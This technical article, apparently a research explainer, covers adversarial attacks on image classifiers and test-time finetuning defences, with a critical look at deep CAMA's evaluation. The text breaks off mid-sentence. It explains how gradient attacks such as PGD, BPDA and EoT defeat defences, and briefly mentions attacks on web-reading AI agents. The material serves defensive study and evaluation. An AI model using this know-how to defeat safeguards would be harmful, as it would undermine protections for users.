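# Test-time finetuning of generative classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples

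## Generative classifiers, adversarial attacks and adaptation at test time

Test-time finetuning defends a deployed classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Before the classifier predicts, an optimiser updates some of its parameters on the input, without access to the correct label. The method suits generative classifiers, which label an image by comparing how probable it would be under each class. These models already include a measure of how well they account for an image, and an optimiser can increase that measure without a label. Deep CAMA, the model in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), uses this method and finetunes only the networks that depend on its variable for tampering. The amount of protection depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the update.

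### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$. It is an input $x'$ for which the distance $\|x'-x\|$ is small and $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack requires $f(x') = t$ for a wrong label $t$ chosen by the attacker.

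A perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ counts as small if its norm is at most a chosen budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it in a few. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses both. The two budgets allow different changes. For example, changing all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

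Pixel scales also cause confusion. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale is therefore 51/255, over six times the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 0.031 as 8/256, which is a negligible difference, but they also normalise ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, so their ℓ2 budget of 0.005 is not comparable with the 0.5 above.

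Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on the images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because each pixel there roughly represents ink or no ink and people can still read the result. The same ε visibly damages a colour photograph.

Evaluations report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under attack.

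### FGSM and PGD

An attacker with access to the model wants the change, among all those within the budget, that most raises the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as a classifier with parameters θ gives the true label less probability. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed how little this takes when the model is close to linear. If a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. That shift grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same step to a nonlinear network, with the gradient in place of the weights:

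$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

With ε = 0.25 this single step made one of their MNIST networks mislabel 89.4% of the attacked digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Under an ℓ∞ budget the update is

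$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where α is a step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result so that no pixel lies further than ε from the original. For ℓ2 the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length and shrinks the total change back to length ε whenever it grows too long. FGSM spends the whole budget on one gradient, taken at the clean image. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget and takes many shorter steps, with a fresh gradient at each, so it can follow a loss that curves.

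Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They also trained networks on PGD examples, a defence known as adversarial training, and measured robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Their conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative, but a defence that runs an optimisation before predicting can easily make the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

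### Classifying with Bayes' rule

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they model only $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier models $p(x|y)$, the distribution of images within each class. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the discriminative approach to telling German from Portuguese by the features that differ, whereas a generative approach would learn each language well enough to produce some of it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that having to model the whole input keeps a classifier from relying on a shortcut such as the background. On Waterbirds, a bird-photograph benchmark with misleading backgrounds, their generative classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.2% for standard discriminative training.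 However, the test did not include adversarial attacks, and resisting a misleading background is easier than resisting an attacker who searches for the worst case.

To get a label out of $p(x|y)$ one applies Bayes' rule over the $C$ classes:

$$p(y_c|x) = \frac{p(x|y_c)\,p(y_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} p(x|y_k)\,p(y_k)}.$$

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) point out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that a generative classifier computes its label probabilities as a softmax over the scores $\log p(x, y_c)$, the same final operation that ordinary networks use, so existing attacks run on it unchanged. Each score is the log-probability of the image together with that label, and the softmax denominator is $p(x)$, the total probability the model gives to the image across all labels, which a discriminative classifier does not model.

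The difficulty lies in computing $p(x|y)$ for something as complicated as an image. The variational autoencoder (VAE) does it with latent variables $z$, unobserved quantities such as writing style that help to explain the input. A network called the decoder turns $z$, and in a classifier the label as well, into a distribution over images. The exact probability would need an integral over every possible $z$, which is out of reach, so the VAE brings in an approximate distribution $q(z|x,y)$ over the latent variables that could have produced this image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, set out the identity behind this for a model without labels. With labels it reads

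$$\log p(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z,y)}{q(z|x,y)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|x,y)\right).$$

The expectation is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The KL term measures the mismatch between $q$ and the true distribution of $z$. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-probability, and the two are equal when $q$ matches that distribution exactly. Training raises the ELBO. At prediction time, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma draw ten samples of $z$ from $q$ for each class, weight them to estimate $\log p(x, y_c)$, and feed the estimates to the softmax.

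One can get $q$ by optimising it afresh for every image, which is slow, or by training a second network, the encoder, to output it in a single pass. The second option is amortised inference, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as sharing one set of parameters across all data points to spread the computation of inference. It is less accurate on any particular image. Cremer and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by optimising the mean and variance of $q$ separately for each image and comparing the resulting bound with the encoder's. On MNIST, the encoder's error accounted for 1.34 nats (units of log-probability with natural logarithms) of a total shortfall of 2.77. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, it accounted for 37.47 nats of 52.22.

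These numbers matter for classification because a small difference in log-likelihood can decide the label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, observe that knowing the label can improve an image's log-likelihood by at most $\log C$, or 2.3 nats for ten classes, while the total is in the thousands. Training only for likelihood therefore does little to make a model classify well. Their basic version scored 56.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding a classification term to the loss raised this to 83.2%. Even an error probability of one in 100,000 requires a lead of only about 14 nats over the other classes, so an encoder error of 37 nats is large. The comparison is loose, since Cremer and colleagues' model had no classes and a similar error in every class would cancel out. But it suggests why searching for better latent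 variables for each image could change the label, particularly for attacked images, on which an encoder trained on clean data may be inaccurate.

### Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays. This part is called the data manifold, and most accounts picture it as a low-dimensional surface for each class. The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples lie away from these surfaces. Suppose this is true, and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". Li, Bradshaw and Sharma argue that under a perfect generative model the altered image would have a much lower $\log p(x, \text{dog})$ than real dogs have, unless the original picture was ambiguous. A generative classifier would then either keep the right label or assign the image a density low enough to justify rejecting it.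 The conjecture also motivates adaptation, because a defence could move the image back towards the surface or adjust the model to cover the alteration.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the conjecture on synthetic letters whose manifold they knew by construction. They attacked a classifier with PGD and then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) found something similar in CLIP, a model that relates images to text: the internal representations of attacked images had more energy in directions where clean data usually has little.

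Stutz and colleagues also searched along the manifold, by perturbing $z$ instead of the pixels, and found misclassified images there. These were harder to find and looked like real variation, such as a hand-drawn 8 without its tail. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, extended the objection to a task where the manifold is known exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. Their network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a version of PGD constrained to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They proved that, for this dataset, any model that misclassifies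 a small constant fraction of the sphere has errors within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a typical point in $n$ dimensions.

The theorem covers only spheres, not photographs. Fetaya and colleagues add a counterexample for generative classifiers. One class consists of a ball and a thin shell around it, with nearly all the data in the shell. The model spreads this class evenly over both. In high dimensions almost all the volume lies in the shell, so the model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Inside the ball, however, it gives the other class the higher probability. An attacker who pushes a point from the shell slightly inwards gets a confident wrong label and a higher likelihood. So a good density model cannot by itself guarantee that attacks look improbable. The experiments support the narrower claim that the easiest attack on an ordinary classifier leaves the manifold,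 presumably because nothing penalises it for leaving. A defence that adds such a penalty gives the attacker a reason to stay on the manifold.

Other explanations, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, do not need the data manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives another, attributing adversarial examples to the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept such as "bedroom". It argues that this set has far too many dimensions and consists mostly of inputs that look like noise to people. If so, steering an image towards higher likelihood under a model helps only as far as the model's likelihoods agree with human judgements of what is likely.

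### What a defence can change after the input arrives

Croce and colleagues divide adaptive defences into those that purify the input and those that adapt the model. A finer division is useful for generative classifiers because the subgroups behave differently.

Test-time finetuning in the strict sense changes the model's parameters. In its simplest form, it takes steps $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \mathrm{ELBO}(x; \theta)$ with a small step size $\eta$, averaging over the possible labels because the true label is unknown. The model can then learn about a kind of tampering that was absent from its training data. However, each update changes the scores of all classes together, and unless the defender resets the parameters, it also affects how the model handles later inputs, including clean ones.

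Searching for latent codes keeps the weights θ fixed and optimises $z$ for each class in turn to find the code that best explains the image under that class. This can remove the encoder's error, but it doesn't change what the decoder can produce. Other defences also keep the weights fixed, but add corrections to activations, the intermediate values inside a network.

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and moves the input towards regions of higher probability under the generative model, for instance by $x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x \log p(x)$. Many purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), light denoising can leave the attack in place, while heavy denoising can erase the details that identify the class or move the image into a different class.

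### What the attacker knows

A static attack ignores the adaptation. The attacker runs PGD against the classifier alone, so the defence receives an image that was not designed to defeat it. Defences tend to look good under this test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two low-compute input transformations that protect AI agents reading web-shop pages, first against attackers unaware of the transformation and then against attackers who included it in their attack. Robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with random noise. The samples were small, but the drops are far larger than the margin of error on the higher figures, which is roughly ten percentage points either way.

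An adaptive attack has the adaptation in view, and its strongest form differentiates through it. This normally assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the parameters and the procedure but not the random numbers the defence will draw. The attacker then needs the gradient of the final loss with respect to the submitted image, including the way a change to the image changes the adaptation. Wesego and Rooshenas write this out for purification. If each inner step is $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L_{\mathrm{guide}}(z_t)$, starting from the attacked image (so $z$ here is the image under repair, not a latent code), the chain rule multiplies together one factor per step,

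$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta \nabla^2 L_{\mathrm{guide}}(z_t),$$

and each factor contains second derivatives. Finetuning the parameters has its own counterpart, since θ′ depends on $x$ through $\eta \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathrm{ELBO}$.

These terms are easy to lose by accident. PyTorch, a standard neural network library, treats an inner gradient as a constant by default, and the attack then runs without an error against a simpler defence than the real one. Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing terms for CLIPure, a published purifier, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% to 0.0%. Memory is the practical obstacle, because a naive implementation stores every intermediate state. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recomputes states as needed, so memory no longer grows with the number of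 steps. Attackers may not need an exact copy of the defence either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) optimised attacks through a lightweight substitute with only three denoising steps, and the resulting images transferred to a family of purifiers that had resisted ordinary PGD.

Some attacks don't use the defence's gradients. Score-based attacks query its output probabilities, and decision-based attacks such as RayS need only the predicted label. Making the gradients unusable doesn't stop these attacks, although every query requires a full round of adaptation. Fetaya and colleagues compared a gradient attack with the boundary attack, a decision-based method that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original. To succeed, an attack had to fool the classifier and evade a detector that rejected improbable images. On CIFAR-10, the gradient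 attack succeeded on 6% and 3% of images for two models, while the boundary attack succeeded on 100% for both. On MNIST, the gradient attack succeeded on 17% and 14%, while the boundary attack never succeeded. Testing with only one of these attacks would have overstated robustness on one of the datasets.

### BPDA and EoT

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker approximate gradients through steps whose own gradient does not exist or is useless. Athalye and colleagues introduced it against defences that clean the image with some function $g$ before classifying it. The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass, so the classifier gets its usual input, and replaces $g$ with a smooth substitute only on the backward pass. Since a cleaning step returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which amounts to taking the classifier's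 gradient at $g(x)$ and applying it to $x$. This gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the substitute on both passes works much worse or fails outright. Croce and colleagues warn that the identity can be a poor approximation of an adaptation loop with many iterations, so a defence may withstand BPDA only because the approximation was bad.

Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. If a defence adds noise or samples latent variables, the gradient from one run reflects that run's luck, and a perturbation that beats one draw may fail on the next. The attacker therefore makes $n$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$, takes the gradient of the loss $L_r$ under each, averages them,

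$$\bar{g} = \frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(\theta, x, y) + \dots + \nabla_x L_{r_n}(\theta, x, y)}{n},$$

and uses the average in PGD. The cost grows in proportion to $n$, which hurts when each draw already contains an optimisation loop. EoT repairs nothing else: Wesego and Rooshenas stress that any number of samples will mislead if each gradient omits the dependence of the adaptation on the input. Many evaluations combine EoT with BPDA for this reason, or with full differentiation where memory allows.

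### Why a failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no change within the budget causes an error. An attack tries only a limited number of changes, so it can miss one that would cause an error. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Counting an input as robust only if it survives several different attacks tightens the bound but does not prove that the input is robust. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it requires showing that no attack can work.

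They also list signs that a gradient attack has stalled, such as random search or a gradient-free attack beating it, or a much larger budget failing to bring accuracy down to zero. These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them does not prove that an evaluation is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of treating them as sufficient in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Calling an attack adaptive is not enough either. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had come with adaptive evaluations. Croce and colleagues' survey of nine test-time defences found overestimates throughout.

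The upper bound on robust accuracy differs widely between two tests of TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose. On CIFAR-10, one version scores 88.3% under a PGD attack that averages over the noise but approximates the purification by a single step. The same version scores 71.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, with gradients through the entire purification. The second test used only 128 images and changed both the attack and the gradients, so the gap has more than one possible cause. The 71.1% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

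## How deep CAMA finetunes its manipulation variable, and the MNIST results

Deep CAMA, short for deep causal manipulation augmented model, is a variational autoencoder with an extra latent variable that represents manipulations of the image. Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li introduced it in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. The model extends the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues, which have no separate variable for manipulations.

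A side effect of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data, motivated CAMA. An ordinary network trained on vertically shifted MNIST digits was worse at reading horizontally shifted digits than a network trained only on clean ones. Widening the layers did not help. A convolutional network's design should make it tolerant of shifts, but training on vertical shifts also made it worse at reading horizontally shifted digits. Training it on horizontal shifts had little effect on its accuracy with vertical ones. No training set can include every manipulation, so CAMA was designed to learn a new one from unlabelled test images.

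### Valid manipulations

The causal graph behind deep CAMA has three arrows, which point to the image X from the label Y and two other variables, M and Z. M represents the causes that someone could alter artificially, such as the position or rotation of a digit. Z represents the remaining causes, such as handwriting style, which nobody can alter in the setting at hand.

Zhang, Zhang and Li call a perturbation valid if it is an intervention on M, which sets M to a new value and changes the image to what the original Y and Z would have produced with that M. Interventions on Y don't count because they change the correct answer, and by definition an attacker can't change Z. Unlike a perturbation budget, this definition doesn't limit the size of the change. Moving a digit across half the image is valid, even though it changes many pixels from black to white and is far outside any usual ε. A small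 change that turns an ambiguous 3 into an 8 may fit the budget but still be invalid.

The argument depends on modularity, the assumption that an intervention on M leaves the mechanism that produces images from Y, Z and M as it was. The model therefore factorises as

$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(m)\,p(z)\,p(y)\,p(x|y,z,m).$$

In real data M might depend on Y, for example if one person scanned all the sevens and tilted the page. Deep CAMA omits this dependence by design. An intervention sets M from outside, which breaks any influence of Y on M, so the factorised form should hold for the manipulated images even if it didn't hold for the training data.

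Two encoders infer the latent variables:

$$q(z,m|x,y) = q(m|x)\,q(z|x,y,m).$$

The first encoder takes only the image as input, although the graph doesn't justify ignoring the label. Once the image is known, its causes become informative about each other. For example, if an image looks like a 9, it probably hasn't been rotated if its label is 9, but it has been turned upside down if its label is 6. An encoder without the label has to cover both cases with one distribution over M. The authors assume that the label can be ignored, and they argue that extracting M from the image alone is what lets the model learn unseen manipulations.

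### Training with M set to zero

If all the training images are clean, the authors set M to a null value, written do(m = 0), and maximise

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y,do(m{=}0)) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y,m=0)}\left[\log \frac{p(x|y,z,m{=}0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z|x,y,m{=}0)}\right].$$

The do notation comes from causal inference and marks an intervention that sets M to zero, rather than an observation that M is zero. The two are equivalent here because no arrow leads into M. For this reason, the NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* called the causal side of the work "somewhat decorative", and also noted that the paper never uses the model for counterfactuals. That seems fair as a comment on the mathematics, but the causal story has one practical consequence, which is that it determines which weights to update later.

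Training at m = 0 also gives the model no information about tampering. The objective above does not contain $q(m|x)$, so the encoder that infers M gets no gradient. In the first decoder layer that receives m, the weights on m are multiplied by zero, so they get no gradient either. After clean training, the connections into and out of M are therefore largely at their random starting values, and the model can't learn what M does until finetuning.

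Some of the training images may already be manipulated. For these the authors infer M along with Z and maximise the full bound, which expands to

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|y,z,m)] + \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}(q(m|x)\,\|\,p(m)) - \mathbb{E}_{q(m|x)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x,y,m)\,\|\,p(z))\right].$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the KL terms penalise latent values that are unusual under the priors. A weight λ balances the clean and manipulated images. Training requires class labels and a record of which images are clean, but no description of the manipulation.

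### Prediction

Deep CAMA predicts labels in the same way as the classifiers of Li and colleagues, except that it first draws a single m from $q(m|x)$. With K style codes $z_c^1,\dots,z_c^K$ from $q(z|x,y_c,m)$ for each label $y_c$, the estimate is

$$p(y_c|x) \approx \mathrm{softmax}_c\left[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x|y_c,z_c^k,m)\,p(y_c)\,p(z_c^k)}{q(z_c^k|x,y_c,m)}\right].$$

The terms $p(m)$ and $q(m|x)$ do not appear because every label shares the same m, so they would cancel in the softmax. Sharing m also means that one unlucky draw affects the scores of all ten digits. The meta-reviewer asked how sensitive the predictions are to this sampling. The paper does not report K or test the effect.

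### How the finetuning works

Because test images come without labels, Zhang, Zhang and Li sum over the possible ones:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_c)\right].$$

Each $\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_c)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x,y_c)$. Exponentials and logarithms preserve order, so the combined quantity is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under any label. The full finetuning objective mixes this with the ordinary labelled bound on clean training data,

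$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean labelled data, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the unlabelled test data, and α sets the balance. The defender must therefore keep some training data available after deployment. One round of finetuning goes as follows:

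1. Take a set of test images. For each image, sample m from the image alone, and sample z for every candidate label.
2. Compute $\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_c)$ for all C labels and combine them into $\mathrm{ELBO}(x)$.
3. Compute the labelled bound on some clean training images and mix the two terms using α.
4. Take a gradient step that increases the mixture, changing only the networks attached to M.

After enough rounds, the defender classifies the test images with the updated networks.

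Finetuning updates the encoder $q(m|x)$ and the part of the decoder that turns m into features. On MNIST, that part of the decoder takes a 32-dimensional m as input and has four layers of 500 units. The layer sizes in the appendix imply that the two networks have about 1.4 million weights and biases in total. The networks that process the label and the style stay fixed, as do the encoder for z and the network that merges all the features into an image.

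The optimiser changes network weights rather than searching for the best m or z for a particular image. The updated encoder then outputs a different m for the same image, and because m is an input to the fixed encoder for z, the style codes change too.

Freezing the other networks should protect clean accuracy because the weights that encode how digits and handwriting look don't change. CAMA also has a shallow merging network and deep networks before it, a design meant to keep the influence of M separate. Clean accuracy could still fall, because a clean image also passes through the encoder for M, and the features computed from m still enter the shared merging network. An update that fits the test images could therefore distort how the model represents clean ones. The labelled term penalises this directly. Some experiments used the do(m = 0) version of that term, which constrains the decoder's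 behaviour at m = 0 but not what the encoder infers from a clean image.

The gradient of the unlabelled term also deserves a closer look:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c \nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_c), \qquad w_c = \frac{\exp[\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_c)]}{\sum_k \exp[\mathrm{ELBO}(x,y_k)]}.$$

The weights $w_c$ are approximately the model's current label probabilities. If two labels have bounds of −100 and −103 and the rest are much lower, the better one gets about 95% of the weight. Finetuning is therefore close to self-training, where a model learns from its own guesses. If an attack has made the model favour the wrong label by a wide margin, nearly all of the gradient improves the model's explanation of the image under that label.

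This can still help, since all the images share the same weights. The M networks can learn what the manipulation looks like from images the model already labels correctly, which may then make the correct label the better explanation for the other images. This should work best when the manipulation has a common form and the model initially labels a fair share of the images correctly. It should work badly when the attack has already fooled the model on almost every image. That would fit the result on a two-class set of photographs, where PGD with ε = 0.2 also defeated the finetuning, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

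### Shifted digits

With clean training data and no finetuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted MNIST digits, and the authors say they do not claim otherwise. Finetuning on digits with the same kind of shift clearly improved its accuracy. The tests covered shift ranges from 0 to 0.9 and, by default, used half of the shifted test images for finetuning.

In experiments that varied the share of test data used for finetuning from none to all, 1% was enough to learn a vertical shift. That is about 100 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. This is the best evidence in the paper that finetuning learns a manipulation rather than fitting particular images, because nearly all the digits that benefited were not used in the update. However, a shift is an easy case because it applies the same simple operation to every digit, regardless of the label or the classifier's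 weights.

Finetuning on vertical shifts did not improve accuracy on horizontal ones; the curves with and without finetuning overlapped. The authors present this as a success because ordinary augmentation with one kind of shift had lowered accuracy on the other. It is a success in that limited sense, but the defender still needs examples of each new manipulation. Finetuning on both kinds of shift improved accuracy on both.

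Another version of deep CAMA learned from labelled shifted digits as well as clean ones, again without a description of the shifts. Reconstructing a shifted digit from its inferred label and style, with m = 0, preserved its identity and moved it to the centre of the image, so M had come to represent position, at least in this case. Training on vertical shifts improved accuracy on vertical shifts even without finetuning, and finetuning improved it further, especially for large shifts. Training on horizontal shifts did not reduce accuracy on vertical ones.

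It is less clear how much of this depends on separating M from Z. The appendix compares deep CAMA with two other latent-variable classifiers, a conditional variational autoencoder and a deep variational information bottleneck. They came close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did much worse under PGD. A reviewer of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* asked for these baselines to be finetuned too, for a fair comparison. The versions in the appendix are discriminative and have no $p(x)$ to maximise, so deep CAMA's finetuning objective can't be applied to them directly. A more useful control would be a generative classifier with one undivided latent variable and some of its weights finetuned at test time. Without that control, we can't rule out that the gains come from updating almost any suitable part of a generative model.

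### FGSM and PGD on MNIST

Zhang, Zhang and Li trained deep CAMA and an ordinary network on clean digits, then attacked both with FGSM and PGD at budgets up to ε = 0.5, using CleverHans, a library of standard attacks. Before any finetuning, deep CAMA was much more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks. Finetuning raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points and didn't change its accuracy on clean test digits.

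These gains are large, but the largest budgets are strange. The decoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the pixels presumably do too. If ε = 0.5 is an ℓ∞ budget on that scale, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5. All test images then become the same grey square, and no classifier can label more of them correctly than the share of the most common digit, about 11%. Any accuracy above that at ε = 0.5 would show only that the attack had failed to find changes that exist. The paper does not report the number of PGD steps or describe averaging gradients over the random draws of m and z, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was at the smaller budgets.

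The finetuning set was also large. The shift tests finetuned on half of the test images by default, but the attack tests finetuned on *all* of them and then measured accuracy on those same images. The result therefore doesn't show whether the update would help with an attacked digit outside the finetuning set. No attack test repeated the 1% experiment, and none used a stream of mixed inputs, in which a few attacked digits arrive among many clean ones and the defender doesn't know which are which. The paper's claim that finetuning takes little compute also assumes that a small fraction of the data is enough, as it was for shifts.

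The clean-accuracy result is more convincing, because the weights finetuned on attacked digits were also tested on clean ones. However, the attacked digits were made from those same clean digits, so the finetuning had already used altered, unlabelled copies of the whole clean test set.

### The attack did not anticipate the finetuning

The attack is static, because the adversarial examples were computed before finetuning and accuracy was measured on the same examples before and after it. The paper describes no attack on the finetuned weights and none that differentiates through the finetuning. The accuracy gain of 20 to 40 points therefore applies to an attacker who computes the examples before the defender finetunes the model.

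A simple test would have partly closed this gap. The weights are fixed once finetuning ends, so an attacker who knows them can run ordinary PGD against them without differentiating through the finetuning. If accuracy fell back to its earlier level under this attack, the update would have learned only the traces of one set of perturbations, whereas if accuracy stayed high, the update would have made the model harder to attack in general, at least with PGD. The defender could finetune again on the new images, and the outcome would then depend on whether the attacker or the defender acts last.

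Because CAMA finetunes on the attacked images, a stronger attacker could choose those images to steer the new weights. A few such images in a batch could then affect the labels the model gives to others. Later work developed such attacks against defences that retrain on whole batches. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* asked for an attack that took the finetuning into account. One reviewer called the finetuning novel and thought it set the paper apart from earlier work, but judged the adversarial robustness "still far from the best defenses".

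Another reviewer asked how the model relates to theorems that limit the robustness of any classifier. Zhang, Zhang and Li reply that such theorems are about classifiers trained on clean data and need not apply to one that finetunes at test time. This seems too quick. The theorem about concentric spheres by Gilmer and colleagues, for example, covers any rule for assigning labels to points, including "finetune on this point, then classify it". If the finetuning uses a batch, the same reasoning applies with the other images in the batch held fixed. Finetuning can reduce the number of errors and make them harder to find, but theorems of this kind still apply to the classifier.

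### Gradient attacks and the missing arrow

The CAMA paper acknowledges a mismatch between its theory and these tests. FGSM and PGD use the label to choose a perturbation, so the perturbation might change the correct answer and need not be valid under the paper's definition. The discussion section states that the model's design excludes gradient-based attacks, because they depend on both the label and the victim model, and gives extending the model to cover them as a future aim. Earlier, however, the paper describes adversarial attacks as a specific type of intervention on M, which is consistent with the discussion only if one ignores how the attacker chooses M.

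That choice matters in the causal graph. For a shift applied to all digits alike, M really is independent of Y. A PGD attacker instead looks at the image, the label and the model's weights and computes the most damaging perturbation for that combination. This restores the arrow from Y to M that the factorisation leaves out, and it adds one from the weights, which finetuning is about to change. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, draw the graph with these arrows included. Kun Zhang is an author of both papers. In their version the perturbation is a function

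$$E = \mathcal{M}(X, Y, \theta, U_E),$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the attacked network and $U_E$ for other randomness, such as PGD's random starting point. Removing θ from the inputs gives a black-box attack, and removing X gives a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many images.

This graph also leads to a different defence. During training, Zhang and colleagues generate adversarial examples against the current network and penalise differences between its behaviour on natural and attacked data. They acknowledge that the result resembles existing forms of adversarial training. It requires an attack in advance, which deep CAMA was designed to avoid, but it trains against perturbations that depend on the label and the weights. Deep CAMA has no term for that dependence, so its gains against FGSM and PGD are an empirical finding that the causal argument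 doesn't predict.

### Synthetic measurements

The causal argument has a fairer test on data where the graph is known. Zhang, Zhang and Li generated 1,000 artificial records, 450 of them for training and 500 for testing, with a label in five classes. The label depends on one group of variables, A. Ten measurements X depend on the label and on five further variables C. A medical analogy would be a pain score, which depends on the illness and also on how a particular doctor uses the scale. The model is now

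$$p(a,c,m,z,y,x) = p(a)\,p(y|a)\,p(c)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x|y,c,z,m).$$

Applying Bayes' rule to a version without the latent variables gives

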